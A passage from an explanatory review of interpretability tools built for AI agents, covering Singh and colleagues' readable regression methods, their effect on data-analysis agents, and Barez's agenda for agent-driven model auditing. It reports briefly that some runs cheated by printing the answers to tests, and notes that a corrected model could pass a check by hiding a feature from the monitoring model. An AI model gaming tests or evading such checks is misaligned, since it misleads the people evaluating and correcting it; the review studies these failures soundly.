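Nine runs produced 467 new methods, which Singh and colleagues compared with 16 existing ones. TabPFN, the most accurate existing method, scored 17% for readability on the 157 later tests. Ordinary linear regression scored 69% but was much less accurate. One of the new methods, HingeEBM, scored 71% and was almost as accurate as TabPFN.

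The successful methods limited the length of their printed text, for example by using a small decision tree or a fixed number of inputs. Many also printed a simplified version of the model. HingeEBM, for example, prints one slope for each input but predicts with a more complicated function. An agent that reads the slopes therefore gets an approximation of the model, much as one that reads SAE features does.

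Some runs also cheated by printing the answers to the 43 tests as part of the model's text. Those models scored much lower on the other 157 tests, which revealed the cheating.

#### Effects on data analysis

Singh and colleagues next gave ten of the new methods to four data-analysis agents. Each agent answered a research question about each of 13 datasets. GPT-4o compared each analysis with one by human experts and scored it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

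| Agent and model | Increase in average score |
|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3 | 7.9% |

As a control, the researchers recommended one of two existing packages in the same words as the new one. This changed the Copilot agents' scores by less than 4% in either direction and raised Codex's by just under 3%. Most of the gain therefore came from something specific to the new package, possibly including the guide the agents received for using it. GPT-4o judged both the readability tests and the final analyses, although the readability scores were similar when other models judged them.

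Codex, the strongest of the four, gained the least, partly because its scores were already high. On a mortgage dataset, for instance, its score rose from 7.2 to 8.0, while that of Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6.

#### How far this applies to network internals

These regression models fit into a few lines of text, but an interpretability tool has to leave out almost everything about its target. An investigator also has to study the target as it is, and can't replace an unreadable model with a readable one as Singh and colleagues could. They leave causal interventions for future work.

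Their testing method is easier to transfer. A developer could show a language model the output of a patching tool and ask which head matters most, whether any head works against the answer, and what would happen if two heads were removed together. The correct response to the last question would be that the output doesn't show this, because it only has results for single heads. Such tests would find outputs that agents misread, although AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap shows that a readable output does not guarantee a successful investigation.

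Both projects changed the form of the tools but kept the tasks that people do. SWE-agent still searches, reads and edits files as a programmer would. Singh and colleagues based their tests on earlier experiments with human readers, and the methods that scored well print short equations and small tables, which people also tend to find readable, though the team did not test the new displays on people. The two studies support adapting a tool's output and error checks to agents, but provide no evidence on whether entirely new tasks would help agents.

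### From a complaint to an operation

A research agenda from the University of Oxford, published in January 2026, would leave the choice of task to the agent. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, describes a system for experts in other fields, such as doctors, who know when a model's answer looks wrong but not how to investigate the model. In one example, a medical model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old patient and the doctor asks why. The agent would then:

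1. Turn the question into competing hypotheses. The patient's age may have affected the advice directly, or it may have activated a more general representation of risk.
2. Choose whether to examine features, circuits or whole layers, and select a tool.
3. Use ablation or patching to check that the components it finds affect the advice.
4. Test the hypotheses on cases that separate them, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few.
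5. Explain the result in medical terms.

If the doctor objects that the model relies too much on age, the agent tries several corrections, measures their side effects and permanently changes the model's weights.

Barez suggests matching the tool to the hypothesis:

| The hypothesis concerns | Suggested tools |
|---|---|
| a single feature, such as age | SAEs, probes |
| the flow of information | circuit tracing |
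| an attention layer | attention scores |
| an MLP's computation | transcoders |

In Brehmer and Munzner's terms, the doctor supplies the "why" and the agent works out the "how". The agent still uses the same operations as human researchers, but the doctor doesn't have to know them.

The table helps only after the agent has formed a hypothesis about the model's internals. The agent can't match "Why not surgery?" to a row until it has guessed whether to look for a single feature or a flow of information. Agents in AuditBench often failed at this kind of step, even when a tool had given them relevant evidence. Barez expects the agent to learn from the results of its corrections which tools suit which problems. He proposes testing the system on models with planted backdoors, biases and false facts, but the agenda contains no results.

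Barez also treats a successful correction as evidence that the agent found the right components. This evidence is weak on its own, because suppressing any component the model needs to advise against surgery could change the advice, even if the component has nothing to do with age. The planned checks for side effects would catch some of these errors, since such a change would probably affect other patients too.

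One of the proposed checks is partly circular. In another example, the doctor asks the system to remove the influence of a patient's hair colour. The system adjusts the target's weights until a separate model, similar to an activation oracle, answers that hair colour has no influence. To confirm that the correction worked, the system then asks the same model about hair colour again on test cases. The target might pass by representing hair colour in a way that the other model can't read.

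A more direct test would be to change the hair colour in the patient's record and see whether the advice changes. The agenda includes tests of how the target behaves with varied patients, and a doctor could judge those results without knowing which operation the agent had chosen.
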